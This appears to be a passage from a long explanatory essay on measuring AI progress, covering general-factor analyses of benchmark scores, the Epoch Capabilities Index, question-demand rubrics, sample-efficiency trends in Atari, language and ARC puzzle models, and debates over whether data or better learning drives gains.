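Every test has a mean of 50. The squared distances of all the scores from 50, which measure how much the scores vary, add up to 6,800. Replacing each model's three scores with its average, so that D has 80 on every test, reduces the total to 6,000. One number per model therefore accounts for 6,000 ÷ 6,800, or about 88 per cent, of the variance.

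The other 12 per cent also has a pattern. A and D do better at law than at maths, while B and C do the opposite. A second number for each model, recording which subject it is better at, would account for all of the remainder.

This calculation is a simple case of principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variance, then the next best sum, and so on. In this table, the best sum happens to weight the tests equally. Factor analysis is a closely related method that separates what the tests share from what is specific to each.

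Ilić's *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (2023) applied factor analysis to two public leaderboards. A follow-up by Ilić and the psychologist Gilles Gignac used a different selection of tests. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applied principal component analysis to models from 21 families. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) also used principal component analysis, with newer and more varied benchmarks.

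| Analysis | Models | Tests | Variance explained by the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić, Open LLM Leaderboard | 1,232 | 22 | 85% |
| Ilić, GLUE leaderboard | 88 | 10 | 85% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Nearly 80% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | About half |

For comparison, the general factor in human test scores usually explains 40 to 50 per cent of the variance. The finding that one factor dominates seems reliable, because different teams reached it with different methods. Ilić also repeatedly drew two separate sets of ten tests at random. The general factor from one set correlated at 0.99 on average with the general factor from the other.

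The exact percentages are less reliable. Ilić's 85 per cent for the larger leaderboard comes from a narrow set of tests, because he dropped those that were too hard for many of the models. Most of the remaining tests were multiple-choice exams from MMLU, on which we would expect scores to correlate. His models were not independent either. Of the 25 he lists as a random sample, three have names that include Llama 2, a family of models from Meta. In his study with Gignac, he included more mathematics tests and got a lower percentage. They point out that their tests did not cover spatial ability, which may have inflated the factor, and they decline to call the factor artificial general intelligence.

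Ruan and colleagues found that three components together explained about 97 per cent of the variance in test scores. The first was roughly an average of all the tests, the second emphasised maths and coding, and the third was mostly programming. Ilić and Gignac expected to find four separate abilities beneath the general one, but found only one, which combined knowledge with reading.

Epoch AI's second component was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it did well at operating software over many steps, but worse at vision and advanced maths. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch AI called the component "Claudiness". It seems to reflect what Anthropic decided to work on. The data also had many missing scores, which Epoch AI filled in using similar models, and this could have affected the size of both components.

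### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) turns the idea of a common factor into a single scale. Its method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that connects them:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

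- C is the model's capability, which is its ECI.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent.
- α is the slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as capability passes the difficulty.

A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores at once. This makes it possible to compare two models that never took the same test, if a third model took both tests. Suppose an old model scored 50 per cent on an easy test and a new model scored 50 per cent on a hard one. Those scores alone do not show how far apart the models are. Suppose also that a third model scored 73 per cent on the easy test and 27 per cent on the hard one. If both tests have a slope (α) of 0.1, the formula puts the third model 10 points above the old model and 10 points below the new one, so the new model is 20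 points ahead of the old one.

The same gain in capability raises scores more on benchmarks with steeper slopes. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. On ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, a model needs only about 13 more ECI points to go from 20 to 80 per cent. On WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems with a slope of 0.08, it needs about 35. The same improvement in a model could therefore look sudden on ARC-AGI and gradual on WeirdML.

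The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130, GPT-5 at 150 and everything else placed relative to them. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10 and 90 per cent, since scores near 0 or 100 per cent carry little information about a model's ability. The current fit covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. The formula does not use release dates or computation figures, so nothing in it forces newer models to score higher. Even so, Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

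Ho and colleagues, who developed the method with funding from Google DeepMind, acknowledge that no single number can fully describe a model's capabilities, but they chose one for simplicity and it worked fairly well. Across benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained 81 per cent of the variation on average. They also checked the scale against time horizons, meaning the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. They fitted a line on about 60 per cent of the models and kept the rest for checking. Capability explained 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62 per cent for single benchmarks, which suggests that combining tests reduces the noise.

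But the formula's errors are systematic. Claude models did better than it predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Newer models are also uneven across subjects. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra has an ECI of 166 overall, 170 for mathematics alone and 164 for software engineering alone. Claude Fable 5.1 has a lower overall score, 164, but a higher one for software engineering, 167.

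Combining benchmarks doesn't remove their problems either. The index still includes SWE-bench Verified and the old version of FrontierMath. Its formula allows for some tests being noisier than others, which helps when errors are random. But if most developers train on similar practice material, scores rise together on many benchmarks, and the formula can't distinguish that from a real gain in capability. Epoch AI accepts that the index can overestimate models whose developers optimise for benchmarks, and sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models (those that anyone can download) do this more aggressively.

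*General capability*, a forum post about measuring AI progress, adds that benchmarks are not independent of the models they measure, because designers may write new tests with current models' strengths and weaknesses in mind. The post also compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not reflect the same difference in ability as the step from 115 to 130. This is a serious problem for the claim that general ability is growing at a constant rate, but it matters less for the weaker claim that this year's models are more capable than last year's.

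### Rating the questions instead of the models

A general factor depends on which models and tests are included in the analysis. Removing the weakest models can shrink the factor, even though the remaining models haven't changed. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou et al., 2025) avoids this problem by starting with the test questions.

They wrote 18 rubrics, each describing levels of one kind of demand, such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning, knowledge of natural science, or working out what other people think. A language model then rates every test question on each rubric. In *Scales++* (2025), which reuses the method, OpenAI's GPT-4o gives ratings from 0 to 5. A question about the causes of a war might get 4 for knowledge of social science and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A question about the cost of that war as a share of national income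 might get 3 for both.

Comparing these ratings with a model's results gives a profile of its abilities. A model might meet level 4 demands for knowledge but only level 2 demands for spatial reasoning. The researchers then train a separate program, called an assessor, to predict from a question's ratings whether the model will answer correctly. They report that it predicts well even for tasks and benchmarks not used to train it.

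This method could fill a gap in Hernández-Orallo's measure of generality, which needs a scale of difficulty that works across different kinds of question. It also suits the forecasters' argument better than a general factor does, because it could show whether models now cope with higher levels of every demand or only some. However, the ratings don't account for a model's training, so two questions with identical ratings can differ greatly in difficulty for a model trained on thousands like the first and none like the second. The ratings also come from a language model and may not reflect what makes a question hard.

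### What else could produce a common factor

Models A to D in the table could have exactly the same scores even if law, maths and coding were unrelated skills, so that improving one did nothing for the others. This could happen if A came out in 2022, B in 2023, C in 2024 and D in 2025, and each year the developers had more money and bought more training data for all three subjects. One factor would still explain 88 per cent of the variance, but it would measure the developers' budget.

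Epoch AI describes these possibilities as two worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers work on all of them because customers want them. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both worlds.

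Greater training computation could raise all the scores together. Ruan and colleagues found that within a family of models, the first component rose with the logarithm of training computation, which explained more than 90 per cent of its variation. The factor could still be real, since more computation could be what produces a deep general ability. But we should expect a strong factor among models of very different sizes whether or not such an ability exists.

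Release dates have a similar effect. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between model rankings on different benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two maths tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks tend to agree more when they cover models released over a wide range of dates, because almost any benchmark will rank a model from 2025 above one from 2019. A fairer check of generality would compare models of about the same age and training computation to see whether those better at law are also better at maths.

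Claudiness gives a hint of what such a check might find. Anthropic concentrated on programming and operating software, and its models became very good at both without becoming exceptional at advanced maths. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that skills don't transfer very far without further work, though it admits the evidence is not strong. This amount of unevenness is also compatible with a large common ability.

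### Piecemeal breadth and evidence of transfer

In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, a letter from December 2025, the computer scientist Andrew Ng argues that developers now add much of a model's breadth piece by piece. The first wave of language models became broad by training on the public web, which covers a huge range of topics, but progress got harder once developers had used nearly all of it. To make a model good at a particular programming language or a niche in healthcare, researchers may have to find or generate a lot of data on that subject, remove poor-quality text and duplicates, and paraphrase the rest. To teach a model to use a web browser, they may build many simulated environments in which it practises a narrow set of tasks. People generalise to a far wider range of tasks after much less reading and practice.

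If Ng is right, a model that handles 1,000 kinds of task might do so because developers worked on each one separately. He has long promoted careful data preparation as the way to improve AI, so he could be expected to favour this explanation, but it also fits how developers spend their money. Epoch AI considers heavy investment in specialised data to be stronger evidence for the contingent world than Claudiness is, but not conclusive, because practice on specialised tasks might transfer well to other tasks. Ng thinks that models generalise to a limited degree, and he expects rapid progress to continue through piecemeal work.

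Some of the best evidence of transfer is fairly old. Given a few examples in its input, GPT-3 got about 80 per cent of three-digit additions right. Its developers searched the training data for the sums in the test and found less than 1 per cent of them, so the model could not have been looking up most of the answers, though it had seen plenty of other arithmetic. When researchers trained Gato further on tasks they had held back, its earlier training helped with some of them but not with the Atari game Boxing, whose images looked unlike most of what it had seen.

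Ruan and colleagues used only models weaker than GPT-3.5 to work out how scores on simple benchmarks relate to performance on agent tasks, which require acting over many steps. The relationship accurately predicted GPT-4's performance on agent tasks, and programming ability contributed most to the prediction. We would expect this result if skills carried over from ordinary tests to agent tasks, but a developer that invested in both would produce the same pattern.

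An experiment with new types of data comes closer to isolating transfer. The Batch's *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3, Runway’s Interactive Worlds* describes how Osman Batur İnce and colleagues adapted a language model to data it had not been trained to read. They first trained a small add-on network to adapt, using text paired with images, audio and video. After being given 32 captioned astronomical images, the system scored more than 215 on a measure of caption quality, against 105 for the next-best method. Here the ability to adapt carried over to an unfamiliar domain. However, the system still needed a ready-made program to encode each type of data, and a simpler method did better with a few thousand examples of molecular structures.

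For general models, Epoch AI suggests testing whether scores on an unusual, uncontaminated benchmark follow the common factor. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what a model saw in training, and so can't tell what would be unusual for it. Real work is one possible source of unusual tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own staff. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. A record score on the index therefore doesn't guarantee competence at a job, but the result can't show whether the models failed to transfer their abilities or the tasks were simply hard.

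Another candidate is a complex board game that Epoch AI turned into a test of learning from experience. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that models struggled with it. The results would count against a common ability if models with a high ECI did no better at the game than models with a low one. Low scores for every model would not alone refute a common ability, just as low scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 did not in 2025.

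## Experiments on how much data learning takes

A benchmark score doesn't show how much practice a system had. AlphaZero played 21 million games during its training. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) calculates that a professional who plays five games a day would need 11,500 years to play that many. If machines are getting better at learning, and not just training more, they should need less and less experience to learn a given skill. Researchers have measured how much experience systems need for video games, simulated robots and, to a lesser extent, language.

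### Fixing the score or fixing the samples

A sample is one unit of experience, such as one action in a game or one token (a word or part of a word) of text. Researchers can choose a level of performance and count the samples each system needs to reach it. Or they can give every system the same number of samples and compare performance. Here are invented scores for an older and a newer method:

| Samples | Older method | Newer method |
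|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 40 | 60 |
| 1 million | 60 | 75 |
| 10 million | 75 | 85 |

With 100,000 samples, the newer method scores 1.5 times as high as the older one. It also reaches a score of 60 with a tenth of the samples the older one needs, which makes it ten times as sample-efficient. Both figures describe the same improvement, but they differ because learning slows down as it goes on, so a modest gain in score can correspond to a large reduction in the samples needed.

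The same thing happens with real systems. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron et al., 2023) introduced a game-playing agent called BBF. It scored about twice as much as its predecessor after two hours of play and reached human level with a fifth of the samples. The improvement could accurately be reported as twofold or fivefold, depending on the measure.

Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, prefers to fix the score and compare how many samples systems need to reach it, because halving the samples means the same thing in every game, while doubling the score may not mean playing twice as well. This method only works if the older systems reached the chosen score, so it measures how much faster machines learn things that machines could already learn, and it misses a system that solves a problem for the first time.

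### Doubling times for games and simulated robots

Dorner collected training curves, which plot score against samples, from published papers on 57 Atari games and two kinds of simulated robot control. In "state-based" control, the program receives exact information about the robot's body, such as the position of each joint. In "pixel-based" control, it has to work out this information from images alone.

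He defined sample efficiency as 1 divided by the number of samples needed to reach a set score. For Atari, the score was the median across the 57 games on a scale where 0 per cent is random play and 100 per cent is a human tester's score. He recorded the best efficiency achieved by each publication date, even if the new paper hadn't improved on it, so that periods of stagnation would count. He then fitted an exponential curve to these values.

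| Tasks | Time for sample efficiency to double | Typical figure |
|---|---|---|
| Atari | 10 to 18 months | 11 months to match DQN, the 2015 Atari agent |
| State-based control | 5 to 24 months | 11 months on average |
| Pixel-based control | 4 to 9 months | 5 months on average |

Doubling every 11 months is roughly a 20-fold improvement in four years, but the rate depends on the target. On Atari, efficiency in reaching the scores of the two earliest agents doubled every 10 or 11 months, but for the scores of two stronger agents it doubled only every 15 or 18 months.

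Record scores also overstate how fast learning from a fixed amount of experience has improved. The best median score doubled about every 23 months with 200 million frames of play per game, and about every 12 months with no limit on frames. Over the same period, the most ambitious projects went from 200 million frames per game to 90 billion, or more than 47 years of play. Dorner concludes that roughly half of the progress in scores came from using more samples, and the other half from better algorithms and more computation.

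Most of the gains in efficiency came from algorithms that can learn from the same sample several times, but some came just from researchers paying attention to the problem. Rainbow, an agent from 2017, became more than ten times as sample-efficient on a set of Atari games when researchers changed its settings two years later, mainly so that it updated its network more often. Such gains are hard to repeat because there is less room for improvement once the settings are well chosen.

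Progress was also uneven. Data efficiency on Atari games barely improved in 2016, then jumped when a new family of methods arrived in 2017. The record for the full set of 57 games was set in 2018 and had not been beaten when Dorner finished collecting data in 2020.

His study has other limits. He didn't rerun any experiments, so he couldn't retune old algorithms that their designers had built for high final scores rather than efficiency. DQN's training curve also fell well short of its reported score, which may exaggerate the improvement since then. He counted only the samples in the final training run, not those researchers used while developing the method. He chose popular tasks, where progress had probably been fastest. He left out physical robots because few researchers had reported results on the benchmarks for them.

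Dorner himself gives a reason not to extend these curves very far. In one task, a simulated body must learn to walk using pixel input. If the trend for that task continued, an agent would learn it from a single sample within six and a half years, which is almost certainly impossible.

### Two hours of Atari

The Atari 100k benchmark fixes the amount of data instead. An agent gets 100,000 actions in each of 26 games, which is just under two hours of play per game, about as long as the human tester had to practise. The benchmark is a fairly clean test of the learning method because the networks usually start from random weights and train on one game at a time, so earlier training can't hide how much data they need.

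SimPLe, a method from 2019, learned to predict the next frames of video from the agent's actions. The agent could then practise inside these predictions without using up its 100,000 real actions. The agent's median score was 14.4 per cent of the human tester's.

Ye and colleagues raised the median to 109 per cent in 2021 with EfficientZero, and the mean to 194 per cent. (Their results section gives slightly different figures, 116 and 190 per cent.) They started from MuZero, which plans by searching through imagined sequences of actions, and made three changes:

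- MuZero learned to predict the future mainly from rewards, which provide one number at a time. EfficientZero also compares its prediction of the next situation with what actually happens, which gives it hundreds of numbers to learn from at every step.
- It predicts the total reward over several steps, not the reward at each one. When a paddle in Pong is out of position, it is easy to see that the player will lose the point but hard to say in exactly which frame.
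- It uses its current model to re-estimate the value of old experience, because the agent was playing worse when it collected that experience.

BBF reached human level in 2023 without planning ahead. Schwarzer and colleagues wanted to use a much larger network, but simply enlarging the predecessor's network made its performance collapse, probably because a large network overfits (learns the quirks of a small set of experiences). They limited overfitting by shrinking the weights slightly during training and periodically resetting much of the network towards random values. After each reset, the agent relearned from its stored experience. It also made eight updates per action, whereas DQN made one every four actions. Like EfficientZero, BBF learned to predict its own future observations, and removing this part hurt its performance substantially.

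The researchers might have fitted BBF's design to the 26 games, so they also tested it on 29 other Atari games. These turned out to be harder, and most of the design choices helped even more on them. On both sets, BBF roughly matched DQN with one five-hundredth of the data. This is good evidence that the improvement in the learning method carries over to other Atari games, though each game still needed its own network.

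The latest method, from November 2026, is more modest. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) trained five BBF networks together and averaged their estimates of how good each action was, which cancels out some of the errors. To save computation, they made only two updates per action. With that limit, the average of the middle half of all runs was 96 per cent of the human score, compared with 84 per cent for a single BBF. The new method needed about eight times as much computing time as the single BBF. A single BBF widened to roughly the same total size as the five networks scored 72 per cent and needed 14 times as much.

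| Method | Mean | Median | Average of the middle half |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe (2019) | | 14% | |
| EfficientZero (2021) | 194% | 109% | |
| DreamerV3 (2023) | 125% | 49% | |
| BBF (2023) | | | Over 100% |
| EfficientZero V2 (2024) | 243% | 129% | |
| DyMoDreamer (2025) | 157% | 71% | |
| Five averaged BBF networks (2026) | | | 96%, with fewer updates |

The figures for DreamerV3 and its successor come from *DyMoDreamer* (2025). Both methods scored lower than EfficientZero did in 2021, so newer methods are not reliably better, though their designers also had other aims. The columns can't be compared, because a few very high scores can pull up the mean. EfficientZero V2, for example, still lost to the human tester in 11 of the 26 games. In Private Eye, where points are rare, it scored about 100 and the human about 70,000.

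Most of the improvement in the median came between 2019 and 2021. This record fits only the weakest of the three meanings of "steady", that the best result never falls.

### Language from a fixed amount of text

BabyLM, a competition that began in 2023, is the closest equivalent to Atari 100k for language. Entrants train a language model on either 10 million or 100 million words, amounts a child could plausibly hear. The organisers then test the model's grammar and its performance on short language tasks.

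In the first year, the winning models beat some models trained on trillions of words. Many teams tried to imitate childhood by training on easy text before harder text, but this mostly didn't help. In the second year, the best entry learned both by predicting the next word and by filling in missing words. The organisers found that entries trained with more computation tended to do better, even though everyone had the same amount of data. From the third year, the organisers limited entrants to ten passes through the text.

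These wins are narrow, because a model can judge which of two sentences is grammatical without being able to hold a conversation or learn a new task from its input. Shortly before the first BabyLM results, Frank (2023) wrote in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* that models trained on human-like amounts of language could at best produce incoherent continuations of a text, with no in-context learning, and BabyLM's tests do not refute that claim.

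In *Pre-training under Infinite Compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues asked how good a language model could get from 200 million tokens if computation were unlimited. The usual approach, training a bigger model and repeating the text more often, eventually leads to overfitting. They found that weight decay, which shrinks a model's weights during training, worked best at about 30 times its usual strength. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models helped further. They estimated that their baseline would need about five times as many tokens to match the two changes combined.

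The fivefold figure is an estimated limit for ever larger and more numerous models, not a result from models the researchers trained. But they did train a single model to imitate a group of models eight times its size, and it kept 83 per cent of the benefit of averaging. Stronger weight decay and averaging also helped BBF and its successor, so some ways of learning more from limited data seem to work for both games and text.

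In 2026, *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* showed that a model can learn language faster after training on data that contains no language. The researchers generated grids whose cells changed from step to step according to a hidden rule, with a different rule for each sequence, and trained a model to predict what came next. After about 160 million tokens of grid data, the model learned ordinary text around 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. The grids helped more than initial training on ten times as much web text. Presumably the model had practised working out rules from its input, which is also useful for language. Whether this is better sample efficiency depends on whether the grids count as data.

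### Needing less data and needing less computation

Most of these methods use less data but more computation, though the warm-up on grids somewhat reduced both. Estimates of "algorithmic progress" usually measure compute efficiency, so using them as evidence about sample efficiency would be a mistake.

Dorner cites an estimate that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, halved every 16 months over six years. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), an earlier study led by Ho, estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

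In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues dispute what such a rate means. They tested many of the innovations from that period on small models and searched the literature for others. Together these accounted for less than a 100-fold gain, although earlier estimates implied more than 10,000-fold. Most of the difference came from changes that save more computation the larger the model is, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. So part of the measured progress in algorithms happened because developers could afford bigger models.

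Compute efficiency can improve even when a system uses more data. In 2022, DeepMind compared two language models trained with about the same amount of computation. Gopher had 280 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens of text. Chinchilla had only 70 billion weights but trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, nearly five times as many, and it did better on most tests. Developers had good reason to follow this example as long as text was cheap and computation was expensive. By contrast, the averaged BBF networks used eight times the computation to score 14 per cent more from the same two hours of play.

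### A child's words and a model's tokens

Frank compares how much text language models train on with how much language people encounter. A child in a talkative environment hears up to about a million words a month, or 60 million by the age of five. A child who hears very little language may get a tenth of that. A 20-year-old who reads two or three books a week may have encountered 400 million words in total.

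Dividing a model's training tokens by each of these gives the following ratios. The last row is for a model trained on 30 trillion tokens, a reasonable amount for a recent model.

| Model | Five-year-old who hears a lot | Five-year-old who hears little | 20-year-old who reads a lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 500 billion tokens | 8,300 | 83,000 | 1,250 |
| Chinchilla, 1 trillion tokens (Frank's rounding) | 17,000 | 170,000 | 2,500 |
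| Recent model, 30 trillion tokens | 500,000 | 5 million | 75,000 |

Counting words instead of tokens would lower all these figures by about a quarter, because many tokens are only parts of words. That makes little difference to gaps this large.

The ratio has grown 60-fold since GPT-3, but recent models can also do far more than GPT-3. Because the table holds neither the score nor the samples fixed, this growth doesn't measure how much models' ability to learn has changed. To measure that, someone would have to find out how much text a current training method needs to match GPT-3.

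Comparing models with children is also difficult because researchers test them differently. Frank notes that they usually give models complex reasoning problems, but give children simple tasks and a lot of help. He expects a gap to remain under fairer tests, since adults can pass most of the models' tests despite having seen and heard far less language.

### The case that data did most of the work

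In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that it is unclear whether training has become much more sample-efficient in recent years. He thinks models have improved mainly because developers gave them more and better data. He counts reinforcement learning as a way of making data, since the developer uses computation to find correct solutions and then trains the model to produce them. A model can find correct solutions this way only if it already has some chance of success, so developers first have to buy demonstrations from human experts.

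According to Patel, this takes hundreds of experts for each skill, even one as narrow as polishing a Word document. The model may then attempt each practice task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might do a textbook problem once or twice. He also says that openly available models lag only about four months behind the best closed ones. Competitors can copy data by collecting a leading model's answers, but not its training tricks, so he argues that catching up would be harder if the tricks were driving progress.

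This evidence is suggestive but indirect. Companies' willingness to pay for thousands of examples shows that the examples are worth the price, but a model might still be able to learn the skill from fewer. Competitors might also catch up because researchers publish their methods or change jobs. The experiments with fixed data are more direct and show that sample efficiency can improve. But they don't show that leading developers use the more efficient methods, and a company that can still buy more data may have little reason to. Patel could therefore be right about the leading models even though better methods exist.

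One objection to the comparison with people is that a pre-trained model should be compared with an educated adult, and its in-context learning with the adult's learning. A good model can often pick up a new notation from one example, or use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its manual once. By this measure, models have improved enormously since they were unable to learn from their input at all. Patel answers that models remain inefficient after pre-training, because an educated person doesn't need 100 teachers to learn another programming language.

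Both sides are partly right, because they are talking about different kinds of learning. In-context learning works well when the material fits into the input and resembles something in the training data. Developers use expensive expert data for skills they want to build into the weights. The natural way to settle the first question would be to count how many examples successive models need on tasks new to all of them. Tests of action efficiency, which count how many actions an agent needs to solve a new environment, come close to this.

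Another reply is that people don't start from nothing either. Frank mentions the theory that infants are born with some knowledge of objects, agents and events. A 2018 experiment by Rachit Dubey and colleagues shows how much people rely on prior knowledge, whether inherited or learned. They had people play a simple platform game, either in its original form or with its ladders, keys, spikes and other objects disguised. Players needed under two minutes for the original game and more than 20 for the disguised one, where many of them moved around almost at random. The disguises hardly affected a reinforcement-learning agent, which had no prior knowledge of what the objects were for.

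Patel replies that the human genome is too small to contain anything like a trained model. He says it is 3 gigabytes, of which only 1 or 2 per cent codes for proteins, while the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. (At two bits per letter, its 3 billion letters would take up less than one gigabyte, which strengthens his point.) He thinks evolution is more likely to have found good settings for learning and good signals to learn from. That would explain why people learn efficiently, but they would still be better learners than the models. The game experiment supports the critics more strongly, because much of what the players knew could have come from earlier experience, which counts as training data.

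One reply is that people also receive a huge amount of non-verbal data. The comparison depends heavily on the unit. Each eye sends the brain very roughly 10 million bits a second, based on measurements in guinea pigs. Over the 200 million seconds that a 12-year-old has been awake, this comes to about 250 terabytes. A training set of 40 trillion tokens, stored at two bytes per token, takes up 80 terabytes. Measured in bytes, the child has received about three times as much data as the model.

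Much of what we see is repetitive, though, and people who are blind from birth learn to talk and reason as well as anyone else. Patel uses this to argue that sensory data can't be what makes people intelligent, and adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in fewer words than hearing people. This is a strong objection to the idea that people need all that visual data, but it doesn't show that they could learn from words alone, because blind and deaf people still touch things, move around and interact with others. The second BabyLM competition adds a little evidence from machines. It had a track for models that learned from images as well as text, and no entry beat the organisers' baselines.

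A further reply is that the brain is simply bigger. It has around 100 trillion connections, while Patel guesses that a leading model has about 5 trillion weights, and larger models do learn more from each token. Patel argues from the scaling law in the Chinchilla study that size can't close the gap. The law predicts a model's loss, meaning its average error at predicting text:

loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

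- N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the error that would remain with unlimited weights and data.
- A, B, α and β are constants fitted to experiments. In the original study, α was about 0.34 and β about 0.28.

If the developer has divided the computation between size and data in the best way, the size term (A ÷ N^α) is β ÷ α, or about 0.82, times the data term (B ÷ D^β). If the data term is set to 1, the two add up to 1.82. An infinitely large model has a size term of zero, so its data term could rise to 1.82 without making the model any worse. Since the data term shrinks with the 0.28th power of the data, the model would need 1.82^(1 ÷ 0.28), or about 8.5, times less data. Patel rounds this to 10, which is far smaller than the data ratios between models and people.

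The calculation applies the law correctly, but the law describes one way of training, in which a model normally sees each piece of text once. The calculation also extrapolates to infinite model size, far beyond where anyone has tested the law. It is therefore good evidence that enlarging today's models won't make them as sample-efficient as people, but much weaker evidence about what a different training method could do.

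### Small models trained only on puzzles

Researchers can use the ARC puzzles to study learning from little data without any pre-training on text. The usual training mix has only around 1,000 public puzzles, each with a handful of worked examples. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (September 2026) described a model with 75 million weights that trained from scratch on ARC data alone. With two guesses per puzzle, it solved about 76 per cent of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles. Training and testing together took a little over four hours on one graphics processor. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, it solved about 17 per cent.

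These are the company's own figures on public puzzles, and scores can fall on hidden ones. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a 2025 model with 27 million weights, scored 41 per cent on the public puzzles, according to its developers. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports a score of 32 per cent on hidden puzzles.

Small models like these depend on what their developers build in. A transformer receives a grid as a string of cells. In a grid ten cells wide, each cell comes about ten places after the one directly above it, but that distance changes with the grid's width. Cognizant therefore labels every cell with its row, its column and the grid it belongs to, which a person can see by looking at the puzzle.

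Developers also use data augmentation, which creates new training examples by altering existing ones. If you rotate a puzzle or swap its colours consistently, the rule usually stays essentially the same. Combining eight orientations with every rearrangement of nine colours would turn one puzzle into about 2.9 million versions. This gives the model more practice, but it also supplies the information that orientation and specific colours rarely matter, which the model would otherwise have to learn on its own.

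Several developers have removed parts of their systems to see what each contributes. All of these scores are for the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1:

| Model | Full score | Change | Score after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognizant's model | 76% | Learns to predict one token ahead instead of four | 70% |
| mvakde's transformer | 44% | No row and column positions | 24% |
| mvakde's transformer | 44% | No separate label for each puzzle | 24% |
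| mvakde's transformer | 44% | Trains on each puzzle separately | 20% |
| HRM | 41% | Trains only on the evaluation puzzles' worked examples | 31% |
| A 50-million-weight transformer | 48% | No training during the test, and one answer instead of 128 altered attempts | 9% |

The second model's results come from mvakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, whose title gives the total cost of training and testing. The last row comes from *arc tiny transformer models*. ARC Prize found that augmentation mattered a great deal for HRM, but that 300 altered versions of each puzzle worked nearly as well as the 1,000 HRM's developers used.

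The position labels account for 20 percentage points of the score of mvakde's model, nearly half the total. Under Chollet's measure of intelligence, they would count as prior knowledge, because the developers knew that the test would consist of grids. Augmentation would be treated similarly. These models show that a system can learn a lot from few puzzles if its designers understand the puzzles well. They are weaker evidence that machines have become better at learning from few examples in general.

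Some learning happens with almost no outside data. CompressARC, which has only 76,000 weights, is trained from scratch on each puzzle, using no others. ARC Prize reports that it solves 20 per cent of the evaluation puzzles, the same share as mvakde's model when that model is trained on each puzzle separately. The rest of mvakde's score evidently depends on learning from many puzzles together.

A model can also get a lot of practice from few puzzles. The Tiny Recursive Model, another small ARC model, scores about as well as mvakde's. According to *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025), it trains for around 750,000 updates of 768 examples each, or about 576 million examples in total. Nearly all of them are repeats or altered versions of the same puzzles.

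A more basic limitation is that HRM receives only the new grid and a label for the puzzle when it answers, not the puzzle's worked examples. It must have learned during training what the label means. A person can study the examples for a newly invented puzzle and try an answer, but HRM has to be trained again first.

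## Tests in unfamiliar environments with no stated goal

General-purpose language models can attempt a new ARC puzzle without retraining by reading its worked examples as part of their input, so their scores are evidence about in-context learning. But the examples show the solver what kind of answer to produce. In ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, the solver gets no examples and has to work out the goal by acting.

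### From puzzles to interactive worlds

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People find this easy. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two testers scored 97 and 98 per cent on the original private puzzles, and the ARC Prize Foundation puts the average time at about 30 seconds per puzzle.

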